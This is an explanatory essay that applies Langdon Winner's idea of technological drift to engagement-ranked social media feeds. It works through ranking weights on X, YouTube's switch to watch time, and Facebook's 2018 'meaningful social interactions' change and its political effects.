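# Engagement-optimized recommender systems as a case of technological drift

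## What technological drift means and how a ranked feed works

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X all use one to fill the feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos that people see when they open the app. Most of these systems rank posts by predicted engagement, putting those the user seems most likely to act on at the top. Engagement means recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. The older chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The big social networks switched to ranking by predicted engagement in the 2010s, and critics have since blamed it for harming attention, politics and adolescents.

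Many of those critics add that nobody planned the damage. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner called this kind of technical change technological drift. People take each step deliberately, but no one anticipates, chooses or controls the accumulated results.

### Winner's idea of drift

Winner wanted a position between two views of technical change. Determinists hold that technology develops by its own laws and that society has to follow. Voluntarists hold that people choose their technologies and have therefore chosen the results. Winner thought people do choose the individual steps, as voluntarists claim, but that they don't thereby choose the combined result. For example, Aristotle Onassis decided to build a fleet of supertankers, and his engineers chose how to build them. It makes much less sense to say that people living near a beach covered in oil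 chose the wreck that caused it.

Winner's best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s the Skolts replaced their dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles to make herding faster. They could now do the annual roundup in one operation, but they gave up the long winter herding that had kept the reindeer used to people, and the animals went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the mechanized roundups strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost cash to buy and run, so many families had to sell their animals and leave herding. A highly egalitarian society very quickly became hierarchical. Winner remarks that the Skolts knew what they were doing when they adopted the snowmobile but did not see these consequences coming.

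Drift is this process on the scale of a whole society. People develop and adopt many technologies, each for a narrow set of reasons, and the technologies then interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated. Unless there is an outright disaster, society has few ways to control what follows.

Politics does not easily make up for this. In the American theory of pluralism, people notice their interests, organize around them and bargain with other groups. That takes time, and with a fast-moving technology people often learn that they have something at stake only after the effects have taken hold. By then they can ask for little more than compensation. Winner calls this kind of politics "barndoor closure", because the horses have already left. He notes that children had been watching television for almost thirty years before social scientists took up its effects on them as a legitimate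 problem.

Winner does not mean the idea of drift to excuse everyone involved. He separates effects that nobody could have foreseen from effects that people could have foreseen and limited, but did not. City noise is his example of the second kind, since anyone could have measured the rise in decibels and acted before it became a health hazard. He describes unintended consequences as "not not intended", because nobody aimed at them but the original plan seldom contained anything to prevent them. He also argues that modern societies count on new technologies doing more than their makers had in mind. They welcome the pleasant surprises as progress and put up with the rest, which on this reading makes the failure to look ahead a kind of decision.

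The obvious worry about the concept is that it covers too much. Winner himself traces the thought that nobody can know the full results of an action back to Solon of Athens. If every action has unforeseen results, then showing that ranked feeds had some tells us very little. A claim of drift has to be more specific, and Winner's account yields five tests for one:

- The people who adopted the technology had narrow reasons, a few immediate purposes, and weighed little else.
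- The effects went well beyond the plan. It is no objection that someone could have foreseen them. It is a serious objection if the people in charge actually did, and went ahead.
- The plan contained no precaution against the harm.
- The means of control were weak once the harm appeared. If a company could have ended it cheaply and knew how, the word drift is too kind.
- The people affected organized late, after the technology had settled in.

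A case can pass some of these tests and fail others, and the results can change over time. For example, a harm that begins as drift stops being drift once the people responsible have read a report about it and can still act.

### From candidate posts to a feed

How the tests apply depends on how a ranked feed works, which is simpler than its reputation suggests. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan found that the large platforms' systems are much more alike than different. X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of its code.

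Scoring billions of posts every time someone opens an app would take too much computation, so a fast, rough search first cuts the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. According to X (2026), the candidates for its "For You" feed are recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts and posts by authors the user has blocked.

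A model then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that the user will take each of a number of actions. At X, these include liking, replying, reposting, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. As Narayanan describes it, the estimate is in effect based on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Similarity here depends mostly on behavior. He calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records of more than half a million videos, which are far more informative than age or hometown. The model finds patterns in the logs, and very little human insight about what hooks people goes into this stage.

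A set of probabilities is not yet an order, because one post may be likely to get a like and another likely to get a reply. So the software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability), taken over all the actions

This score is the ranking objective, the quantity the system maximizes when it orders the feed. The model learns the probabilities from data, but employees set the weights. Unwelcome actions such as blocking and reporting get negative weights, which lower a post's rank.

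Suppose a feed has to rank two posts for a user, a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's post mocking a politician. All the numbers below are invented, and the probabilities are much higher than real ones. According to Narayanan, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1 in 100 of the posts recommended to them.

| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Jibe: probability | Jibe: points |
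|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Report | −200 | 0.0001 | −0.02 | 0.001 | −0.20 |
| Score | | | 0.28 | | 0.45 |

The jibe ranks first because of the reply weight, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo and ten times as likely to report the jibe. Lowering that weight from 10 to 4 would put the photo first, with a score of 0.22 against 0.09 for the jibe. The order flips at a weight of 6.6. The code contains no rule about politics or quarrels. An employee who raised the reply weight to get more conversation on the platform would have promoted the jibe without considering posts like it.

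Real weights used to be hard to find. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that researchers complained the code X released in January 2026 was not much use for understanding how the platform worked. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reported that the company released the weights too in August. A walk through that code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, gives 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. These weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other people have done, so people who divided 234 by 0.5 were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. The numbers are lopsided partly because reports are very rare, so even a strong prediction of one is a tiny probability and needs a large multiplier to matter.

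The weights also keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (December 2026), Mick found that a like had a weight of 0.708 and that the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" had changed four times since August, from −43.2 to −55.72.

After computing the sum, the software adjusts some scores. In the August code, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so one account cannot fill the screen. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. The software then sorts the candidates, takes the top 50, runs final checks for spam and violence, and shows about 35.

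The app logs what the user did with each post, including whether they ignored it, and engineers use the logs to train the next version of the model. The logs cover only posts that the system showed, and people pay more attention to posts near the top, so engineers have to separate how much users like a post from the effect of its position. The logs also contain more data on actions that take little effort. YouTube's researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained their model on watching rather than on thumbs-up ratings or surveys because they had vastly more data on watching. If a user watches an angry video to the end and regrets it, the training data still include that view as a positive example.

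### Why a proxy parts from its goal

Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of the actual goal. A company wants advertising revenue, users content enough to come back, and perhaps some civic good. These goals don't help software decide which post to show one person at one moment, so it uses engagement, because every post shown produces an immediate response that it can count.

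The problem with proxies is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The usual wording is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This happens for two separate reasons, and both apply to feeds.

One is pure selection. Write the engagement that a post attracts as E = V + G, where V is its value to the user and G is everything else that makes people click, such as anger, a misleading headline or morbid curiosity. Across ordinary posts E is a fair guide to V. But a feed does not show ordinary posts. It shows the few that came top out of thousands, and a post can get there by having a high V or a high G. If V and G are independent and both follow bell curves around zero, the expected value of a post with engagement E is

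E × (variance of V) / (variance of V + variance of G)

With equal variances, a post that scores 4 points above average on engagement is on average only 2 points more valuable, and the other 2 points are bait. In this mild case, selecting harder for engagement still adds some value. If extreme bait is more common than extreme value, the top of the ranking can be nearly all bait. If whatever raises G also lowers V, pushing engagement up can leave the user worse off than no ranking would.

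The other reason is that creators change what they post to score well on the target. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often users clicked on them, and sexualized and misleading thumbnails spread until the company switched to watch time, as Narayanan recounts. Creators still do this on X, which now labels posts that push people to reply. A labeled post is supposed to lose the points for its predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that the final setting needed for this was turned on. Each such change fixes a proxy that creators have learned to exploit, and they then start trying to exploit the new one.

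Winner saw this in American schools, where students spent much of their last years practicing for multiple-choice entrance tests and teachers worried that writing was in decline because the tests did not measure it. But he thought a worse problem than bad measurement could arise, which he called reverse adaptation, where people adjust their ends to suit the technical means they have. A company in this position comes to think that good numbers are its purpose, whereas under Goodhart's law it still wants satisfied users and misreads the numbers as a sign that it has them.

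A company can try to detect the gap with an A/B test, in which it gives a changed feed to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. This works well over days or weeks but less well over a year, because few companies will wait that long. Facebook once waited that long in a test of notifications and found that sending more of them raised engagement at first but eventually lowered it. Narayanan points out that the method fails even in principle for harm to a whole society. If a feed is bad for elections, for example, the control group lives with the same results.

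### Three accounts of what happened

There is no serious dispute about how ranked feeds work, but people disagree about how to interpret their history. On the drift account, companies adopted engagement as a convenient proxy, and the harms were unplanned results that their engineers then struggled to undo, as when Facebook changed its weights in 2018 in the hope of friendlier conversation. On the chosen-design account, the companies knew about the harms and accepted them for business reasons. This fits Edelson's argument in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that business models drive the design of feeds and that the safest choice is not always the most profitable. On the demand account, the feeds gave people what they and their societies already wanted, and the anger and distraction would have emerged in some other way under any ranking.

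## How predicted engagement became the target, 2006 to 2017

People who disagree about the roles of drift, design and demand mostly agree on the sequence of events. Over about eleven years, the large platforms moved from lists that a user could have sorted by hand to feeds that only a prediction model could produce. They made this change in separate steps, each of which addressed a real problem.

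### Facebook's News Feed and EdgeRank

Before September 2006, Facebook users had to visit their friends' profiles one at a time to see what they were doing. News Feed put these updates on the home page. Within days, hundreds of thousands of users joined protest groups, many complaining that the feed felt like stalking. But Ruchi Sanghvi, the feed's product manager, later recalled that use of the site had doubled. Facebook, then in its third year, added privacy controls and kept the feed, already giving more weight to usage data than to users' complaints.

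Facebook next had to deal with the volume of stories. By 2013 it counted about 1,500 that it could show an average user on each visit. Its early method for choosing among stories was a formula called EdgeRank, which its engineers described at a developer conference in 2010. An edge is anything a person does to an item, such as posting it, liking it or commenting on it.

score of an item = sum of (affinity × weight × time decay), taken over all its edges

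Affinity is how much the viewer has interacted with the person behind the edge. Weight depends on the kind of action, and a comment counts for more than a like. Time decay makes older edges count for less. A close friend's comment from an hour ago could therefore lift an old photo above an acquaintance's new post.

Facebook's engineers gradually replaced EdgeRank, which added up what people had already done, with models that predicted what each viewer would do next. By 2013 they had stopped using the name EdgeRank. Publishers who depended on Facebook for traffic learned to ask readers for likes and to write headlines that left out the main point of the story. Facebook started demoting both kinds of post in 2014.

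### YouTube gives up clicks

YouTube had run into the same trouble earlier and made a bigger correction. When the engineering director Cristos Goodrow took over search and recommendations in early 2011, his team was training its software to maximize views. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* gives his example of the problem. A user searches for footage of a recent fight and clicks on a video with a punch in the thumbnail, but the video only shows a man in his living room talking about the punch. The user leaves and tries another video, and the software counts each click as a success.

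On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time the main factor in its recommendations. Daily views immediately fell by about 20%, while the number of visitors held steady and watch time rose. Creators called to say the site was broken. One told Goodrow that he had quit his job to make his videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. Goodrow considered the videos misleading.

YouTube accepted a 20% drop in its best-known metric to get rid of clickbait, which makes it hard to call the company indifferent to its users. But it also stood to gain, because longer viewing left more room for ads, as Goodrow noted. YouTube told creators much the same in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, adding that households still watched several hours of television a day and that "we've got a lot of growing to do".

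The new target was the length of the whole viewing session, so a video also earned credit for what people watched after it. Some creators had shortened their videos so that more people would finish them, and others had padded theirs. YouTube warned that neither would help. After experiments it summed up as "less clicking, more watching", YouTube then also began using watch time to rank search results.

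Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company thought watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, while a spokeswoman said the aim had been to reduce clickbait. Both claims can be true, because a viewer leaves a fake fight clip within seconds but may watch a conspiracy film for an hour.

### How a model learns to count minutes

Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described the system that YouTube built around this target. Its ranker learns from records of which videos the site showed and which of those people clicked. The standard method for such data, logistic regression, estimates the odds of a click, meaning the number of clicks divided by the number of showings without one. YouTube changed the counting. A showing that nobody clicked still counts as one, but a click counts in proportion to the time watched, so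 a click followed by six minutes of viewing counts as six. The odds become

total minutes watched / number of showings without a click

Most showings get no click, so the bottom number is close to the number of all showings, and the result is close to the average minutes watched per showing. *Notes of YouTube Recommendation 2016* (2020) derives the same approximation from Bayes' theorem. Here are three invented videos, each shown 1,000 times:

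| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Weighted odds | True minutes per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake fight clip | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | 30/940 = 0.032 | 0.030 |
| Real fight footage | 20 | 6 | 120 | 120/980 = 0.122 | 0.120 |
| Conspiracy film | 10 | 40 | 400 | 400/990 = 0.404 | 0.400 |

Ranking by clicks would put the fake clip first. Ranking by watch time puts it last, as YouTube intended, but puts first a film that 99 out of 100 people ignored. The approximation is good here because clicks are rare. If half of all showings led to a click, the odds would be twice the true figure.

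The real model made a separate estimate for each viewer, so the film would rise mainly for people similar to those who watched it. Expected watch time was only the base of the final score. Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017) quotes the paper's description of the ranking objective as "constantly being tuned based on live A/B testing results".

### Twitter and Instagram in 2016

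Unlike YouTube, Twitter and Instagram had users who followed more accounts than they could keep up with, and a chronological feed buried anything posted while those users were asleep. Instagram said in March 2016 that people missed 70% of the posts in their feeds on average. Its head, Adam Mosseri, later added that this included almost half of the posts from close connections. In February 2016, Twitter began putting the tweets it predicted a user would care about at the top of the feed, first as an option and within weeks as the default.

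Both companies measured what users "care about" by predicting their actions. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) explains that Twitter's models estimated the chance of a like, retweet or reply from the content of the tweet, the histories of the reader and the author, and how often the two had interacted. Instagram's models predicted, among other things, whether a user would like, comment on or save a post, or pause on it for a few seconds. Posts that drew quick responses now reached more people, and Instagram users soon formed "pods", groups whose members agreed to like and comment on each other's posts as soon as they appeared.

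In a post for TensorFlow (2019), the blog of Google's machine-learning software, Twitter's engineers wrote that ranking led to more conversations and return visits, and that surveys also found users happier with their timelines. The surveys are useful evidence because conversations and return visits are forms of engagement, which the ranking was designed to increase.

### How tests and targets set a direction

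Platforms didn't need a master plan to become optimized for engagement, because many small changes could add up to that result. An engineer proposes a change, runs an A/B test and launches the change if the chosen metrics go up. When the chosen metric is watch time, whatever tends to rise with watch time accumulates too. Suppose a company launches 100 changes, each of which raises watch time by half a percent. Together they raise it by 65%. If each change also increases the viewing of misleading videos by half a percent, that viewing rises by 65% as well, although no single test would have given anyone reason to worry.

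Company targets increased the pressure to raise engagement. In late 2012 YouTube's managers set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level in 2012, and they reached it a couple of months early. Fortune reported that such metrics guided most business and technical decisions at YouTube, including how it paid its staff and how it built its recommender. Advertising also rewarded engagement, and for years Facebook warned investors in its filings that a fall in engagement could significantly harm revenue.

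In May 2018, a Facebook employee wrote an internal presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?" The employee answered "probably", and added that it felt "slightly blasphemous" to ask. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) published the presentation from documents that the former product manager Frances Haugen gave to Congress. Use dropped immediately wherever the company switched ranking off, and so many experiments had favored ranking that colleagues took its value on faith.

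The same employee argued that good ranking changes what friendship on the site means. It hides the posts of people one barely knows, so there is no downside to accepting their friend requests. Friendship then comes to mean that the person might post something interesting one day, instead of "I care about you". People with hundreds of such friends share less about themselves, and bad content can spread through more connections. This argument is a conjecture, and colleagues disagreed in the comments. But if it is right, A/B tests would miss this harm just as they miss harm to elections.

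All of this fits Winner's description of deliberate steps that add up to an unplanned result. But it doesn't prove the drift account, because someone chose which metrics a change had to raise, and setting a tenfold growth target is a fairly large decision.

### An objective in print

The public first saw one of these objectives in full in 2023, when Twitter published its ranking weights along with much of its code. The largest weight, 75, was for a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with. Social Media Today lists others, including 12 for opening the author's profile and liking or replying to a tweet there, and 10 for staying in the conversation for at least two minutes. The table compares some of the 2023 weights with those of August 2026.

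| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Following the author | none | 4 |
| Copying the link | none | 20 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

In the 2023 column, one reply is worth 27 likes. According to Twitter's own notes, engineers first set the weights so that each action contributed about equally to the average score, which gives rare actions large weights. They then adjusted the weights from time to time to improve the platform's metrics. So the weights too were partly a product of testing, and probably not a statement of values.

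In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, Narayanan pointed out that the formula was not in the code, because it changed so often that Twitter stored it separately. He was glad that the formula had no term for pausing on a post while scrolling, since people pause at things they would never choose to see. By May 2026, X's published list of predicted actions included pausing.

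Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, object to adding up the weighted predictions, rather than to any particular weight, because enough of one reaction can then always replace another. With the 2023 weights, a 27% chance of a like adds as much to a tweet's score as a 1% chance of a reply. Among tweets from the 2024 US election with equal total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement on those linking to low-credibility sources and 46% on those linking to high-credibility ones. Li and Gao rebuilt the ranker in a simulation and found that changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between the two groups, and sometimes widened it. Holding a tweet back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did narrow it. They treat replies as a sign of careful thought, though many replies, such as those to politicians, may not be. A simulation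 also cannot show how people who post would respond to the new rule.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the code X released in 2025 backward from the finished timeline and found 13 places where running code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and they were getting harder because X had handed some of the work to its language model, Grok. The release also contained code from 2023 that the system no longer used. In May 2026, X published a small ranking model that outsiders can run, and in August it published weights that Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, read as a shift toward favoring shares. Outsiders still can't confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

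### TikTok drops the followed accounts

Until about 2017, most social feeds ranked posts from accounts the user had chosen to follow, although YouTube had long recommended strangers' videos. TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance launched outside China in 2017, made videos from strangers the default. Its For You feed fills the screen with one video at a time, and new users can start without following anyone. Because each video plays alone, the app gets a clear signal every few seconds about whether the user watched or swiped away. The objective was still predicted engagement. An internal document that The New York Times described in 2021 gave a simplified score that added up weighted predictions of likes, comments, plays and playing time.

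TikTok's ranker could draw on posts from the whole platform, not just from accounts the user followed. A few hundred followed accounts produce a limited number of posts a day, so even a crude ranking of them has to show much of what the user asked for. Picking the top few posts out of millions instead of hundreds makes the selection problem behind Goodhart's law worse. Creators also lost some of the protection of a loyal following, since each new video had to hold strangers' attention from its first seconds.

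Rivals copied the format within a few years. Instagram introduced Reels widely in 2020, and YouTube began testing Shorts the same year. In July 2022 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that recommendations from accounts people did not follow made up about 15% of the Facebook feed and that he expected the share to more than double by the end of 2023. Instagram withdrew a full-screen test that month after loud complaints from users. The recommendations came back anyway, and by early 2024 made up more than half of what people saw on Instagram. By then Twitter was drawing about half of its candidate posts from accounts the user didn't follow.

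## The drift account and Facebook's 2018 change

The best case for the drift account is Facebook's 2018 attempt to make its feed better for people, which seems to have made it worse. In January of that year, Facebook gave the feed a new target, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a weighted count of reactions, comments and reshares. Within a year, its own researchers were warning that the new target rewarded outrage.

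### Why Facebook changed the target

Mark Zuckerberg announced the change on January 11. According to Fortune (2018), he told his product teams to stop focusing on relevant content and start helping people have more meaningful social interactions. He cited research finding that watching videos passively was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018) described the aim as a feed "less about consuming media in isolation".

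Facebook also made the change because engagement was falling, a reason it publicized less. In the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz drew on internal memos that Frances Haugen later gave to Congress. They reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, that users had been writing fewer original posts for years, and that staff feared people would eventually leave. Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* reported that daily users in the United States and Canada fell at the end of 2017 for the first time. Facebook's data scientists never worked out why engagement was dropping, but they suspected that professional video was part of the problem.

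So more conversation between friends looked good for users and for the business. In a training video, one employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, then pointed out that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Facebook also acted on this concern for users. It told investors that it had already cut the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users, partly by showing fewer viral videos.

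### How Facebook scored an interaction

Facebook's staff had a little over a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, they based the weights partly on a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also drew on experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments, which they used to predict how many more original posts people would write after receiving such feedback.

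A like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", was worth 5, and so was a reshare with no added text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. It counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare also counted if it had a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

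Suppose the software can show a user either a friend's birthday photo or a post about immigration that will start an argument among strangers. This example uses invented interaction counts and assumes a multiplier of 1 for friends.

| Expected interaction | Points each | Photo: number | Photo: points | Quarrel: number | Quarrel: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 60 | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 10 | 50 | 12 | 60 |
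| Significant comment | 30 | 4 | 120 | 30 | 900 |
| Sum | | | 230 | | 968 |
| After the closeness multiplier | | × 1 | 230 | × 0.3 | 290 |

The quarrel scores higher even though the photo gets more than seven times as many likes and Facebook discounts strangers' interactions by 70%. The photo would score higher if a significant comment were worth less than about 18 points.

The definition of "significant" made this worse, because "Happy birthday, Grandma" is too short to qualify, while "You have no idea what you're talking about" qualifies easily. The launch weights did not distinguish kind comments from cruel ones, or "love" reactions from "angry" ones. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that Facebook's survey research looked quite limited, since there was no mention of asking people about the content of posts or comments. Many people said they cared little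 about having their posts reshared, but Facebook seems to have overridden this finding, since a reshare with a few words added earned the top score.

A Facebook spokeswoman replied that MSI was no "sea change", because the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. She added that the company had tested three versions on some users before the launch. Both points are fair, and even EdgeRank had given comments more weight than likes. But a test on some users cannot show how publishers and politicians will behave once everyone's feed has changed.

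### What users and publishers noticed

The plan partly worked. In tests Facebook ran in August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, the fall in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. However, Metz reported an internal note from November 2019 that credited MSI with higher revenue and more time spent looking at the feed. Both can be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook, but Facebook probably gave up less than Zuckerberg had suggested.

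Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had fallen. The company's researchers also wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". That alone doesn't prove the change did harm, because reshares may always have been worse than other posts, but a formula that gave a reshare up to 30 points was bound to promote more of whatever people reshared. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes an internal Facebook analysis from 2019 in which posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale. This is close to the bad case of Goodhart's law, in which the things that raise engagement also lower value.

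Publishers lost readers, as Facebook had warned they might. In the first half of 2018, traffic dropped by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site for local forums. That fall, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain about which posts still did well. He cited BuzzFeed's "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti said his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

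BuzzFeed had an obvious interest in blaming the algorithm, but a Facebook researcher checked its claim in a November 2018 memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" The researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and that the same was true across a wider set of 13 popular publishers and domains. This doesn't show that the comments caused the clicks, because a divisive article might attract both clicks and angry comments, but either way publishers had a reason to write divisive articles.

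### Political parties adapt to the feed

Political parties also complained about the change. Facebook researchers visited parties in Europe and wrote in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but that "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

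This is what Winner called reverse adaptation. The Polish team started with what the feed rewarded and fitted its messages to that, whereas a party normally decides what to tell voters and then looks for a way to reach them. A change of tone is a mild case, because a party can attack its opponents without changing its program. Some European parties told Facebook that they had gone further and shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. If that is true, the feed was helping to set parties' political goals as well as their tone.

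The claim that Facebook's 2018 change turned Poland's major parties negative may not be entirely true. In a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), the analyst Dominik Batorski compared the parties' official pages over time. He found that negative posts became more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Facebook's researchers did not name the party behind the 80% estimate, and Batorski's analysis left out the unofficial pages, where much of the fighting took place. There is therefore some outside support for the claim that incentives changed, but much less for the claim that this made the major parties more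 negative.

The political scientist Kevin Munger argues that a feed matches producers with consumers, so it makes no sense to study its effect on consumers alone. There is some evidence that producers in the United States adapted. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected posts from a sample of the pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. They used earlier trends to project what would have happened without the 2018 change. The political share of posts was 15.5% higher than projected in the first year and 22.1% higher by the fourth, although the number of political posts barely changed. Zaman and colleagues take this to mean that the feed filtered out non-political posts. But they counted what pages published and could not see what the feed showed, so it is more likely that non-political pages posted less once they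 lost their reach.

### Evidence from outside Facebook

The memos and complaints are leaked documents selected by people who were worried, and they mostly report impressions with no control group. A few outside studies offer stronger evidence.

Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, tracked American users' engagement with 1,231 popular news sites from 2017 to 2020. Engagement fell until the end of 2017 and then rose for two years, so Facebook seems to have got the recovery it wanted. At about the same time, the gap between the news that liberals and conservatives clicked on widened moderately, and engagement with low-quality sites rose. Users at both political extremes comment more often per post they see than moderates do. Fraxanet and colleagues suggest that if comments count for more in the ranking, the posts that extreme users like rise in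 everyone's feed, get more comments and rise again. They acknowledge that one result doesn't fit this explanation. When Facebook reduced the weight on reshares in 2020, engagement fell but the gap widened even more, though the pandemic and an election make that year hard to interpret.

The emphasis on friends may have caused some of the damage by itself. In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw (2025) measured how much more a reshare raised an article's exposure among politically similar users than among dissimilar ones. This measure rose by 117% at the time of the change. Users also became more likely to reshare news that suited their politics when they saw it, and unreliable mainstream outlets gained on reliable ones. Shaw's explanation is that people are more willing to share partisan news when they expect their audience to approve. If this explanation is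 right, lowering the weight on comments would not have solved the whole problem, because the change was meant to bring people closer together.

Neither study has a comparison group of people the change could not reach. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio came closer in *Ranking for engagement*. They compared Italians who formed their political opinions through the internet with other Italians, and American Facebook users with non-users, before and after the change. They concluded that the change contributed to ideological extremism and to affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. But Italy held a general election in March 2018, which may have affected people who follow politics online differently from everyone else.

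Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, found that interactions with local Republican parties' posts jumped relative to those with local Democratic parties' posts near the end of 2018, long after the launch. The jump occurred only on Facebook. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* quoted Reuning as saying that the timing fitted what others had seen of Facebook's changes, but that the researchers could not identify the cause without access to the algorithm.

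### Facebook's defense and the five tests

Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reported the company's reply to the Journal. A spokesperson said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that engaging with friends and family was better for people than the alternative. Another spokeswoman said that if Facebook were the chief cause of polarization, polarization would be rising wherever Facebook was popular, and that it wasn't. These are good answers to the charge that Facebook divided the world, but the researchers' charge was much narrower. They thought the new weights rewarded hostile posts, which could be true even if partisan divisions had long been growing.

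The political effects of Facebook's 2018 change count as drift. Facebook set the weights for narrow reasons, to increase interaction between friends and stop the fall in engagement, and the effects on politics went well beyond that plan. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, said the platform had become so complex that Facebook didn't understand how the change might backfire. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that a staff member had asked whether counting reactions five times as much as likes would fill the feed with controversial posts, but one employee's question doesn't show that the people in charge knew. The publishers' loss of traffic does not count as drift, because Facebook expected it.

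The episode mostly meets the test of precaution, though this is a closer call. Facebook had a team that limited harmful posts, and its software could halve a bad post's score. But some posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top even after the cut. This general safeguard was badly matched to a formula that gave so much weight to arguments.

The 2018 change also mostly meets the test of late organization. Republican officials complained to Facebook in June 2018 and Peretti did so that fall, but they acted separately. The Polish team had already rewritten its posts by the time Facebook's researchers recorded its complaint. Ordinary users and voters could not object to the memos until the Journal published their contents in September 2021.

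The episode fails the test of weak control because employees could change the weights and Facebook could move quickly when usage suffered. In April 2018 it found that MSI was reducing its daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it was mixing more video back into the feed in 11 countries. It had no comparable response to outrage. According to the November 2018 memo, the financial incentives the algorithms created did not appear to fit the company's mission. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting reshares that had traveled far from the original poster, and executives later declined to apply a similar fix across the platform. Drift fairly describes the launch and most of 2018, but the description gets harder to defend after the memo, and harder still after the proposal and the executives' refusal.

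## The chosen-design account and what the companies knew

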